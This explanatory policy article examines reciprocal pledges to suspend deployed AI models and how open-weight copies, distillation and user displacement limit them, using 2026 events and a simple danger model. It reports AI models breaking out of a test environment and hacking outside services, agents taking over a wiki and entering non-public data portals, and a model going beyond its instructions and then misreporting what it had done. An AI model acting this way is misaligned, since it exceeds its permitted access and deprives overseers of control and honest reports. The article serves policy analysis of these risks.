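# Open-weight AI models and pledges to suspend AI systems

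## What a suspension pledge would switch off and what it would leave running

A reciprocal suspension pledge is an AI developer's promise to stop serving its models to users if the other developers who sign the pledge do the same. The idea is part of a wider debate about how AI companies might slow down together when a danger appears. That debate intensified in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into outside computer systems.

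A suspension pledge applies to models that a company can turn off because it runs them on machines it controls. But developers have published many other capable models as files, which people and companies have downloaded and now run without the developer's help. Those copies would keep answering questions and writing code even if every signatory kept its word on the day of a suspension. How much the suspension would achieve while they kept running, and whether any pledge could cover them too, depends first on what a model is and who holds it.

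### Weights, services and files

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of work. The finished weights are saved in a set of files, which can be copied as easily as any others.

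Running the finished model takes far less than training it. A computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, passes them through the weights layer by layer and calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. None of this requires contact with the developer, or even an internet connection. The main hurdle is having enough memory for the weights, which is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes and a model with a trillion needs 2,000. Engineers often compress weights to half a byte each, which reduces the small model to 4 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop, and the large one to 500, which requires a server with several data-centre chips.

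A closed model's weights stay under the developer's control. Users send text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights for download, whatever the licence says. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a court may punish a breach, but neither stops the file from running. The same company can have both kinds of model. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models and publishes those of its smaller Gemma models. OpenAI, best known for the closed models behind ChatGPT, published the weights of two models in August 2025. A company could therefore sign a suspension pledge in good faith and be able to carry it out for only some of its products.

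People can also use a model to make other models, called derivatives. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. They can also compress it, merge it with another model, or train a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Fine-tuning, compression and merging require the weights, so outsiders can do them freely only with open-weight models. Distillation requires only the outputs, so some of a closed model's abilities can end up in a model that its developer has never seen.

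### One switch-off order, two models

To suspend a closed model, a developer changes a setting on the servers that receive requests, and anyone who asks for the model then gets an error message. The developer's chat application shows a notice, or switches to an older model if the pledge permits that. Some closed models also run in the data centres of cloud companies that resell access, so the developer has to get those companies to suspend the model too. There are few of them, and each has a contract with the developer. Versions that customers fine-tuned through the developer's service also stop, because they run on the same servers. Automated agents that use the model lose access to it, even halfway through a task.

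The weights stay where they were. This makes the suspension easy to reverse, but it also lets the developer's own staff keep running the model for research, testing and programming. The best-known accident of 2026 happened during a test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and four other services. An order to stop serving customers would have left that test running. A pledge meant to prevent such accidents has to cover internal use explicitly.

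If the developer of an open-weight model received the same order, it could shut down its own chat service. It could also delete the files from its page on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face from which people download weights, which would stop new downloads from that page. It could only ask people who already had copies to stop using them. Hosts, the companies that load open-weight models onto their own servers and sell access, have complete copies and can run them without connecting to the developer's machines. The same is true of copies in a bank's server room, on a university cluster or on a laptop. An ordinary downloaded copy does not contact the developer before it answers, so the developer cannot send it a stop signal, and the person running it may never hear of the order. Derivatives would also keep running, many of them under names that don't show which model they came from.

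Alaga and Schuett noted this asymmetry in 2023 in *Coordinated pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They wanted developers to restrict access to risky models already in use, but observed that a developer cannot do this once it has open-sourced a model. They therefore proposed that participating developers should not open-source frontier models (roughly, those at or near the limit of current capability) and should offer them only as a service. They added that the vast majority of models are nowhere near the frontier and that publishing those is often valuable.

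### Pausing, pacing and suspending

Public discussion often conflates pausing, pacing and suspension, which are quite different promises. A company that pauses training stops producing new weights but keeps its existing models in service. Pacing is milder. The company deliberately slows the rate at which its new models become more capable, and it also leaves existing models in use. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that made the word common, that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Suspension would switch off models people are using today, but would not by itself prevent a company from training the next one.

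The bill falls in different places. A training pause costs a company future products. A suspension costs it revenue from the first hour, and costs its customers whatever they had built on the model. Checking compliance differs as well. Anyone with an account can test whether a suspended model still answers, whereas a training run happens out of sight, which is why Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who would have "employee-like access" to each company. (Internal use of a suspended model would be just as hard to see as a training run.)

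The promises also differ in timing, and this matters most for open-weight models. A developer who pauses or slows training can prevent a dangerous model from ever existing. Suspension comes after release, when the developer of an open-weight model can no longer shut it down alone.

The reciprocal condition exists because of competition. A company that suspends its models alone loses customers to its rivals, and if the rivals' models share the danger, the danger continues. Fortune (2026) reported experts making the same point about slowing development. They said that no single company can credibly do it alone, and that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at once and let outsiders verify that a slowdown is happening. If all signatories stop together, none gains customers from another. Open-weight copies undermine this arrangement because they compete for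 the same customers and no one can sign for all of them.

### What developers have promised so far

The scheme by Alaga and Schuett is the closest precedent for a reciprocal suspension pledge, although it was a research proposal and not a company's promise. It starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer pauses further development and deployment of that model and similar ones, access to similar models already in use, and publication of related research. Other developers are then told, either directly, through a public announcement or by a shared auditor, and they pause the same activities. During the pause, the developer of the failed model contains it, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only when the model meets agreed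 safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to put this into practice: a voluntary version that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a common auditor, and a legal duty. They did not settle how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as "similar", though they suggested architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. They also warned that competitors who agree to stop selling something may break antitrust law. Any suspension pledge made today would face all of these problems.

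Three years later the companies themselves took up the subject, though they wrote mostly about development. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies devise a coordinated way to pause the development of advanced systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an open letter signed by 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked for "the option to buy time" out of fear that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand it.

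On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) remained on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout. Forlini called it the company's first pause in development over safety. OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model named Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a rating at which its own rules required a pause in development. Under its new procedures, staff must pause a training run or evaluation at once if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an automated alert is a false alarm. OpenAI did not make its pause conditional on anyone else pausing, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that laboratories and countries should start building tools to coordinate.

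The endorsements of pacing all came on Saturday, 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published the essay in the morning, Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The four men supported pacing but had not agreed on what "slow" would mean. Only Amodei made a firm commitment, which was to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and he also cautioned that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that at about the same time Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Such a body could hold back a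 model before launch, but it would need a further power to withdraw one afterwards.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. As quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not break into systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor are to check that this monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports.

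The accord comes closest to suspension in its duty to see that problems "are remediated". A company could remedy a problem by taking a model out of service, but the choice stays with the company that found the problem, and the quoted terms don't require the other five to respond. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Deadlines followed in December, requiring the companies to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by the end of that month, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures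 latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that the consequences of missing these deadlines are unknown.

In November, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay's five principles for legislation are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. LaCasse noted that OpenAI made a public statement on what AI regulation should look like at about the same time. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting King Charles III called. The commitments include keeping humans in control of AI systems, but LaCasse reported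 that it is unclear how binding they are.

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have promised to switch off its deployed models if rivals switch off theirs. Developers have paused training, endorsed pacing and accepted audits. The terms of a reciprocal suspension pledge are still open, including whether it would address published weights.

### Three reasons to suspend a model

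What a suspension has to reach depends on why the developers call it.

The simplest case is a fault in one model. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI withheld the model before launch, so this was not a suspension, but the same fault found a week after launch would have been an obvious reason for one.

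A developer in that position has little need for a reciprocal pledge. It can withdraw the model, repair it and bring it back, and rivals whose models do not share the fault have no reason to stop. Open-weight copies of other models hardly matter either, because users who switch to them get away from the fault, which is the purpose of the suspension. The exception is a model distilled from the faulty one, which may have picked up some of the same behaviour. If the faulty model is itself open-weight, a pledge among closed developers does nothing about it.

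The situation is different when the danger comes from capability itself, because every model above some level then carries it. Pachocki took roughly this view of the whole field in September 2026. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Amodei likewise urged every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened at that company, and worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

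This reason best fits a reciprocal pledge, because one company's withdrawal leaves the danger in place at all the others. It also requires a capability threshold and a way to measure which models exceed it. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute it, so the same threshold could in principle apply to open-weight models. Whether those models exceed it depends on the capability lag, which is how long ago the best closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current level. If only closed models exceed the threshold, their developers can remove the danger from public use by themselves, but not if open-weight models exceed it too. Either way, the suspension should last until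 someone can show that safeguards work, which may take much longer than repairing a single fault.

The remaining reason to suspend a model is misuse by people. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism as a risk separate from loss of control, and the distinction holds here because a model can do exactly what its user asks and still do great harm. The developer of a closed model can normally close the offender's account instead of suspending the model. Switching the model off for everyone makes sense only when that fails, for instance when a trick for getting past the safeguards spreads faster than the company can block it, or when defenders need a few weeks to fix a weakness that the model has made easy to exploit.

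Open-weight copies matter most when developers suspend closed models to stop an attacker. An attacker who loses access to a closed model has good reason to look for a substitute, which only has to be good enough for the attack and may be much less capable than the suspended model. Displacement, the movement of users from suspended closed models to open-weight ones, would be a side effect if the suspension were instead a response to a fault in one model.

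## The view that suspending closed models achieves little

One objection to a suspension pledge is that the signatories would bear the whole burden while much of the danger continued on machines they do not control. The people still running downloaded models could include those the suspension was meant to stop.

Few people have argued that suspending closed models already in service would achieve little. Most of those who have made similar arguments were objecting to slower training or new regulation, so their points only partly apply to suspension.

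### Who makes the argument

The most prominent critic of the September slowdown was David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Berkowitz reported that Sacks and others in Silicon Valley spent the day of Amodei's essay arguing that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. That argument was about development, as was Sacks's own post that night, which Constantin (2026) quotes at length in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks wrote that the easiest way for the two companies to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He objected to their asking for a government approval process and for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", but he did not object to a voluntary slowdown.

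In late June, while a government order was keeping two Anthropic models offline, Sacks warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undercut President Trump's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on several tests. Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules," in a post quoted by Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was arguing against bans on data centres and government approval of new releases. The article added that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release of an open-weight model. The same point applies to a suspension.

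Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, also wrote about the development race, calling a slowdown "painful self-sabotage", but he discussed control after release as well. He read Amodei's plan as requiring every model to have an owner who can pull it back if something goes wrong, and pointed out that open-weight models have no such owner. He did not fault them for this, since they are meant for anyone to build on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models are "pushing advanced capabilities beyond any single company or government's control".

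The clearest statement about deployed models is in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, where the journalist Gordon (2026) wrote that people who download open models effectively sidestep any attempt by developers or governments to control access. He expected the June order against Anthropic to push users towards such models.

These writers disagree about whether there is much danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Anyone who agrees with him can simply object that suspension sacrifices a lot and prevents little. The futility argument is for people who accept the danger and still have to decide whether switching off closed models would reduce it.

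### From switch-off to displacement

The argument has three steps.

If closed developers suspended their models, downloaded copies of open models would keep running, and so would the products built on them. Leavy cites a count of three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a family of open Chinese models. That overstates the number of users, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but it suggests how widely the files have spread. Many of the copies are now inside other companies' products. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports two of Sacks's examples, the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. In August he added Harvey, a legal-technology company that had built a model on Kimi K3, and said that restricting open models would not stop China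 from building "the Next Kimi" (Benzinga, *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China*, 2026).

Users then move to the copies, whose lower prices were already attracting them. Gordon puts the price of a million tokens (word fragments) of output at $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were shifting to cheaper Chinese models even before Kimi K3 appeared. Many customers of a suspended service would therefore already have a substitute set up.

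Some evidence suggests that users would not move to open models quickly. The investor Tunguz (2025) looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can reach hundreds of models, and found that open models' share of use had stayed at 22–25% over the previous year, apart from a brief spike to 35%, even though they were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones. Evidently many customers did not see them as good substitutes. But those customers could still buy the model they preferred. A suspension would remove that option, and some people who would never have switched for a lower price would then do so to keep working.

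The last step is that the copies have weaker safeguards. A closed developer can screen requests, keep records and close an abuser's account. Someone running a copy at home can train away its refusals, and no company sees what they ask it. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, that open-weight models are "very difficult to apply guardrails to", and their use is just as hard to monitor. Amodei sells a competing product, though in the same statement Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The point about monitoring applies most to copies that people run themselves, since a commercial host can monitor its customers.

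This last step implies that displacement could make a suspension harmful, not just less effective, because some users would move from a service that monitors for abuse to one that doesn't.

### The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

The movement of users can be checked against one real suspension, although a government ordered it and it covered only one company's models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce told the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for every customer to comply, according to a statement reproduced in *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026). Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the order on 1 July, and access returned two days later.

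The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) measured each company's share of the tokens that users sent to models on OpenRouter. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

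The figures don't establish that. Z.ai announced a strong new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, four days into the suspension, and it would probably have gained users anyway. GLM's gain was also about twice Anthropic's loss. The daily figures suggest that the launch mattered more than the order. The older GLM-5.1 had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. On the three days after the order it handled fewer, between 36 and 50 billion, and it jumped to 231 billion only on the day of the announcement. Two of those three days fell on a weekend, but a rush of stranded Fable users should still have shown up. (The same daily figures imply that GLM started at between 1% and 2%, so the "zero" is wrong as well.)

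This also doesn't show how many Fable users moved to open models. Anthropic's total traffic on OpenRouter fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens a week, and some Fable users presumably switched to the company's other models. A suspension of all leading closed models would remove that option. On the other hand, OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, because the service is designed for switching between models. One forecast quoted in the post was "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some of their work to GLM and keep the rest where it was.

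### An illustrative model of displacement

In a simple model, the argument depends on four quantities. Let *c* be the share of all use that is on the models to be suspended, and *o* the share on open copies. Let *r* be the fraction of suspended use that moves to open copies, while the rest stops. Let *h* be the danger of an average open use relative to an average closed use, so that *h* = 2 means the open use is twice as dangerous.

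Before the suspension, total danger is *c* + *oh*. Afterwards the closed use has gone, the original open use remains, and the displaced use has joined it, so the total is *oh* + *crh*. Subtracting the first total from the second gives the change:

*c*(*rh* − 1)

Danger therefore falls when *rh* is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. The table uses *c* = 0.75, *o* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.6. The open share is close to what Tunguz found for 2025, but the values of *r* and *h* are invented for illustration.

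| Relative danger of open use (*h*) | Danger before | Danger after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −100% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.35 | −60% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −30% |
| 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.17 | none |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.40 | +12% |

The shares *c* and *o* affect the size of the change but never its direction, which is useful because the shares are shifting. The news site Forkast reported that by mid-2026 Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled 46.4% of OpenRouter's tokens, against 35.7% for American models. If use were split equally between closed and open models, the 60% fall in the table would shrink to 47% and the 12% rise to 7%.

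A suspension can also achieve little without backfiring. Suppose only a tenth of users move to open models, but open use is five times as dangerous as closed use. Then *rh* is 0.5 and danger falls by only 19%, because most of it already came from open copies before the suspension. This is a better argument for futility than the prediction of a mass migration, and it doesn't require many users to move.

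### What the model leaves out

The model has a single *h*, but its value depends on why the developers are suspending. If a fault is confined to one closed model, *h* is zero and displacement does not matter. If the danger comes from capability, *h* depends on how capable the open copies are, which testing would have to establish. Weaker models lower *h* and missing safeguards raise it, and the balance may differ between tasks such as writing malicious software and designing a pathogen.

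Attackers are also less likely than ordinary users to wait for the closed model to come back, so they are overrepresented among the users who move. Suppose one user in a thousand is an attacker, and attackers do all the harm. If 60% of ordinary users move but 90% of attackers do, the relevant *r* is 0.9, and the suspension backfires once *h* exceeds 1.11. Surveys of customers or traffic would miss this because nearly all the users they measure are ordinary ones.

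A suspension also takes AI systems away from defenders, an effect the model does not include. Gordon writes that before the June order, institutions in about 15 countries had received Mythos to find security weaknesses in software. A hospital or bank that loses such a tool may be slower to repair its systems just as attackers turn to open models. Defenders are also more likely than criminals to obey a request to stop using a downloaded copy.

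Other omissions make the model too pessimistic about what a suspension would achieve. With *r* = 0.6, open use would nearly triple, from 0.25 to 0.70 of the original total, and hosts may not have enough chips to serve it. If they don't, users would move slowly at first, and any delay has some value. The model also assumes that every closed developer signs. If one stays out, users can move to that developer instead of to an open copy. That would keep them on a monitored service but also reward the company that refused.

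### Whether developers would still sign

Displacement can also weaken a pledge before anyone uses it, by reducing what a developer expects to gain from suspending. Suppose a company values removing all the danger at *V* and expects to lose *K* by suspending. It has reason to suspend if the proportion of danger removed, multiplied by *V*, is greater than *K*. In the table's example, *V* must exceed about 1.7 times *K* when *h* = 0.5 and 3.3 times *K* when *h* = 1. When *h* = 2, no value of *V* is high enough.

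The cost of a suspension also rises as more customers switch to other models, because they may not come back. The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's limits on Fable, though it has since rebounded. Z.ai used the same episode to advertise, telling customers that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable", Gordon reports, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. The reciprocal condition does not protect signatories from a company like Z.ai, which gains for as long as the suspension lasts.

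These expectations probably matter more when someone calls for a suspension than when companies sign. Signing is easy for a company that doubts the conditions will ever be met. Once a call comes, every signatory faces an immediate loss, and a reluctant one can say that stopping would not help. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5. According to Delante's *US government suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company objected that models already available to the public, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had capabilities equivalent to those that worried the government. A reciprocal pledge would address that objection by requiring OpenAI to suspend GPT-5.5 as well, but it would not address it if the equivalent model were open-weight.

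Anthropic had made a related point about development, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it wanted. A commentary on Amodei's September essay quoted the remark. The usual remedy is a reciprocal agreement, but that raises the antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett warned of, and here Sacks's objection to a "cartel" does apply to deployed models. Companies that cannot get legal protection for such an agreement may decline to sign even if they expect no displacement.

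A developer might still suspend a model when it expects total danger to stay the same, because doing so limits its own liability. Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. A company is liable for harm done by its own product but not by a stranger's copy of another company's model, so suspending limits its exposure wherever its users go. That incentive is about to grow in Europe, where, Constantin notes, standalone software will count as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Strict liability makes a producer pay for damage from a defective product even if it was not negligent. This could persuade a company to switch off its own model, but it gives the company no reason to care whether the harm moves elsewhere.

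Recent events also count against the idea that no company will act while others carry on. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects including alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But all of Anthropic's current models stayed on sale, so the share price is poor evidence of how investors would react to a suspension that cut off revenue from those models.

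## The view that a suspension limited to closed models still buys time

A suspension can be worthwhile even if it covers only closed models. If those models are more dangerous than the open ones, switching them off removes the worst of the danger until the open models catch up. In the meantime, developers could repair their models and other organisations could strengthen their defences.

Most of the writing in support of this view, like most of the writing against it, is about slowing development, so its arguments apply only in part to a suspension.

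### The most capable models and the largest fleets

Closed models currently lead by a clear margin. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), by the Chinese commentator 祁 (2026), describes the latest ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each score 62. The highest-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47, so no Chinese open-weight model scores higher than that.

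The difference is larger on some of the tasks that worry governments most. British and American government institutes tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 known weaknesses in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models took full control of the target, the most serious result, on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

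These scores overstate what a suspension would take away from criminals, because the institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past them. The full difference in scores matters more for accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no malicious user.

The number of agents matters as well as their ability. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could hijack the internet, and the size of a swarm depends on how many chips are available to run it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one, and infers that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Switching off the American closed models would therefore stop most of the largest fleets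 of agents. But the ratio compares countries, and American chips can run open models too. If cloud companies rented their idle chips to hosts of open models, large fleets could return, though with weaker models.

A suspension prompted by a fault in one model can remove the danger for as long as the suspension lasts, because unrelated open models do not share that fault, however capable they become. According to Parrack, over the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, pulled US Census data using access keys they found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia.

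Customers who switched from those agents to an unrelated open model might still have had similar problems. Companies train their agents in broadly the same way, by rewarding them for completing tasks, and Amodei reported similar but less severe incidents across the industry. If this training method causes the fault, unrelated models can have it too, and suspending only closed models removes only part of the danger.

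### How far a lead allows a slowdown

Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead. If the leading American companies are six months ahead of China, they can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. If they take longer, he fears, an authoritarian government would have the most powerful AI. In a July statement published by Anthropic, he described the worst outcome as a government using such models to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people.

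Amodei hoped that slowing down would buy "even an extra year or two", but he said in his July statement that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, the democracies could not slow down for a year by themselves without losing their lead. Either China would have to slow down as well, or the democracies would first have to lengthen their lead, which is one reason he wants stricter chip controls and action against distillation.

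Some writers think the lead is the wrong measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead refers to and how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Parrack argues that the advantage in computing power matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American laboratory could therefore give up part of its lead and still keep pace while using only a fraction of its chips for research.

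Parrack's pacing, however, is nearly the reverse of a suspension. It restricts research "while continuing to deploy AI", so the country keeps its nine-to-one advantage in working AI systems. A suspension gives up that advantage for as long as it lasts, but it reduces the research lead only indirectly, for instance by leaving companies with less revenue to spend on chips. Amodei's limit therefore applies less strictly to a suspension than to a slowdown in training, although a government that relied on the suspended models for defence would be affected immediately.

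The most direct reply to Amodei came on 1 December from tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They support pacing among American companies even if no deal with China is possible. What matters, they argue, is how large the gap would be "if we slowed down", because some of what China gains each month comes from the United States. They divide the sources of Chinese capability in two:

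| Home-grown | Derived from the United States |
|---|---|
| Domestic computing power | Smuggled computing power |
| Domestic talent | Distillation from American models |
| Domestic data | Purchased training environments |
| | Espionage and returning researchers |
| | Help from American models in doing the work |

If Chinese companies' progress is largely home-grown, they will keep closing the gap whatever the leaders do. But the more it depends on American models, the more they will slow down when the leaders do, and the lead could then last longer than its present length suggests. The blog post *America First* had suggested in the summer that slowing American models alone might slow progress worldwide without a treaty. It described this as speculation and called for measuring how much each foreign release owes to American models.

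A suspension would cut off only two items in the right-hand column, distillation and help from American models. Smuggled chips would still work, and researchers would still have the knowledge they gained in California. Of all the American sources, tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to fix.

### How much open models learn from closed ones

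Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, and the dispute is over how much this helps them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found the methods becoming more sophisticated. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of the practice, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say it is not the only explanation for China's progress.

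The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's own allegations, and that a shrinking gap in test scores cannot show how much of the progress came from distillation.

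The effect is hard to judge from raw counts. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, analysed the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Moonshot and MiniMax together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thought could meaningfully improve a model. A comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

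Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tried to estimate how much computing power a follower can save through distillation, in which one model learns from another. Part of its evidence was a set of small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on a set of difficult science questions, against 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 33.8% on the science questions. Epoch AI concluded, from what it called patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but it doubted that this was enough to make up for having a tenth of a leader's chips.

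The sceptics argue that distillation helps mainly with the middle stage of training. After the initial training on text, a developer trains the model on worked examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A closed model's outputs are most useful as worked examples. They are much less useful for reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that reinforcement learning produces the real leaps in capability, and that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese companies much. DeepSeek had already shown that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without any worked examples, though less efficiently.

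Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Lambert (2026) replied in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. The dates support this. Fable 5 appeared 37 days before Kimi K3, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and the June order kept it offline for about three weeks of that time. Moonshot would have had a little over two weeks to collect outputs, train on them and finish the model. It could still have trained on outputs from earlier versions of Claude.

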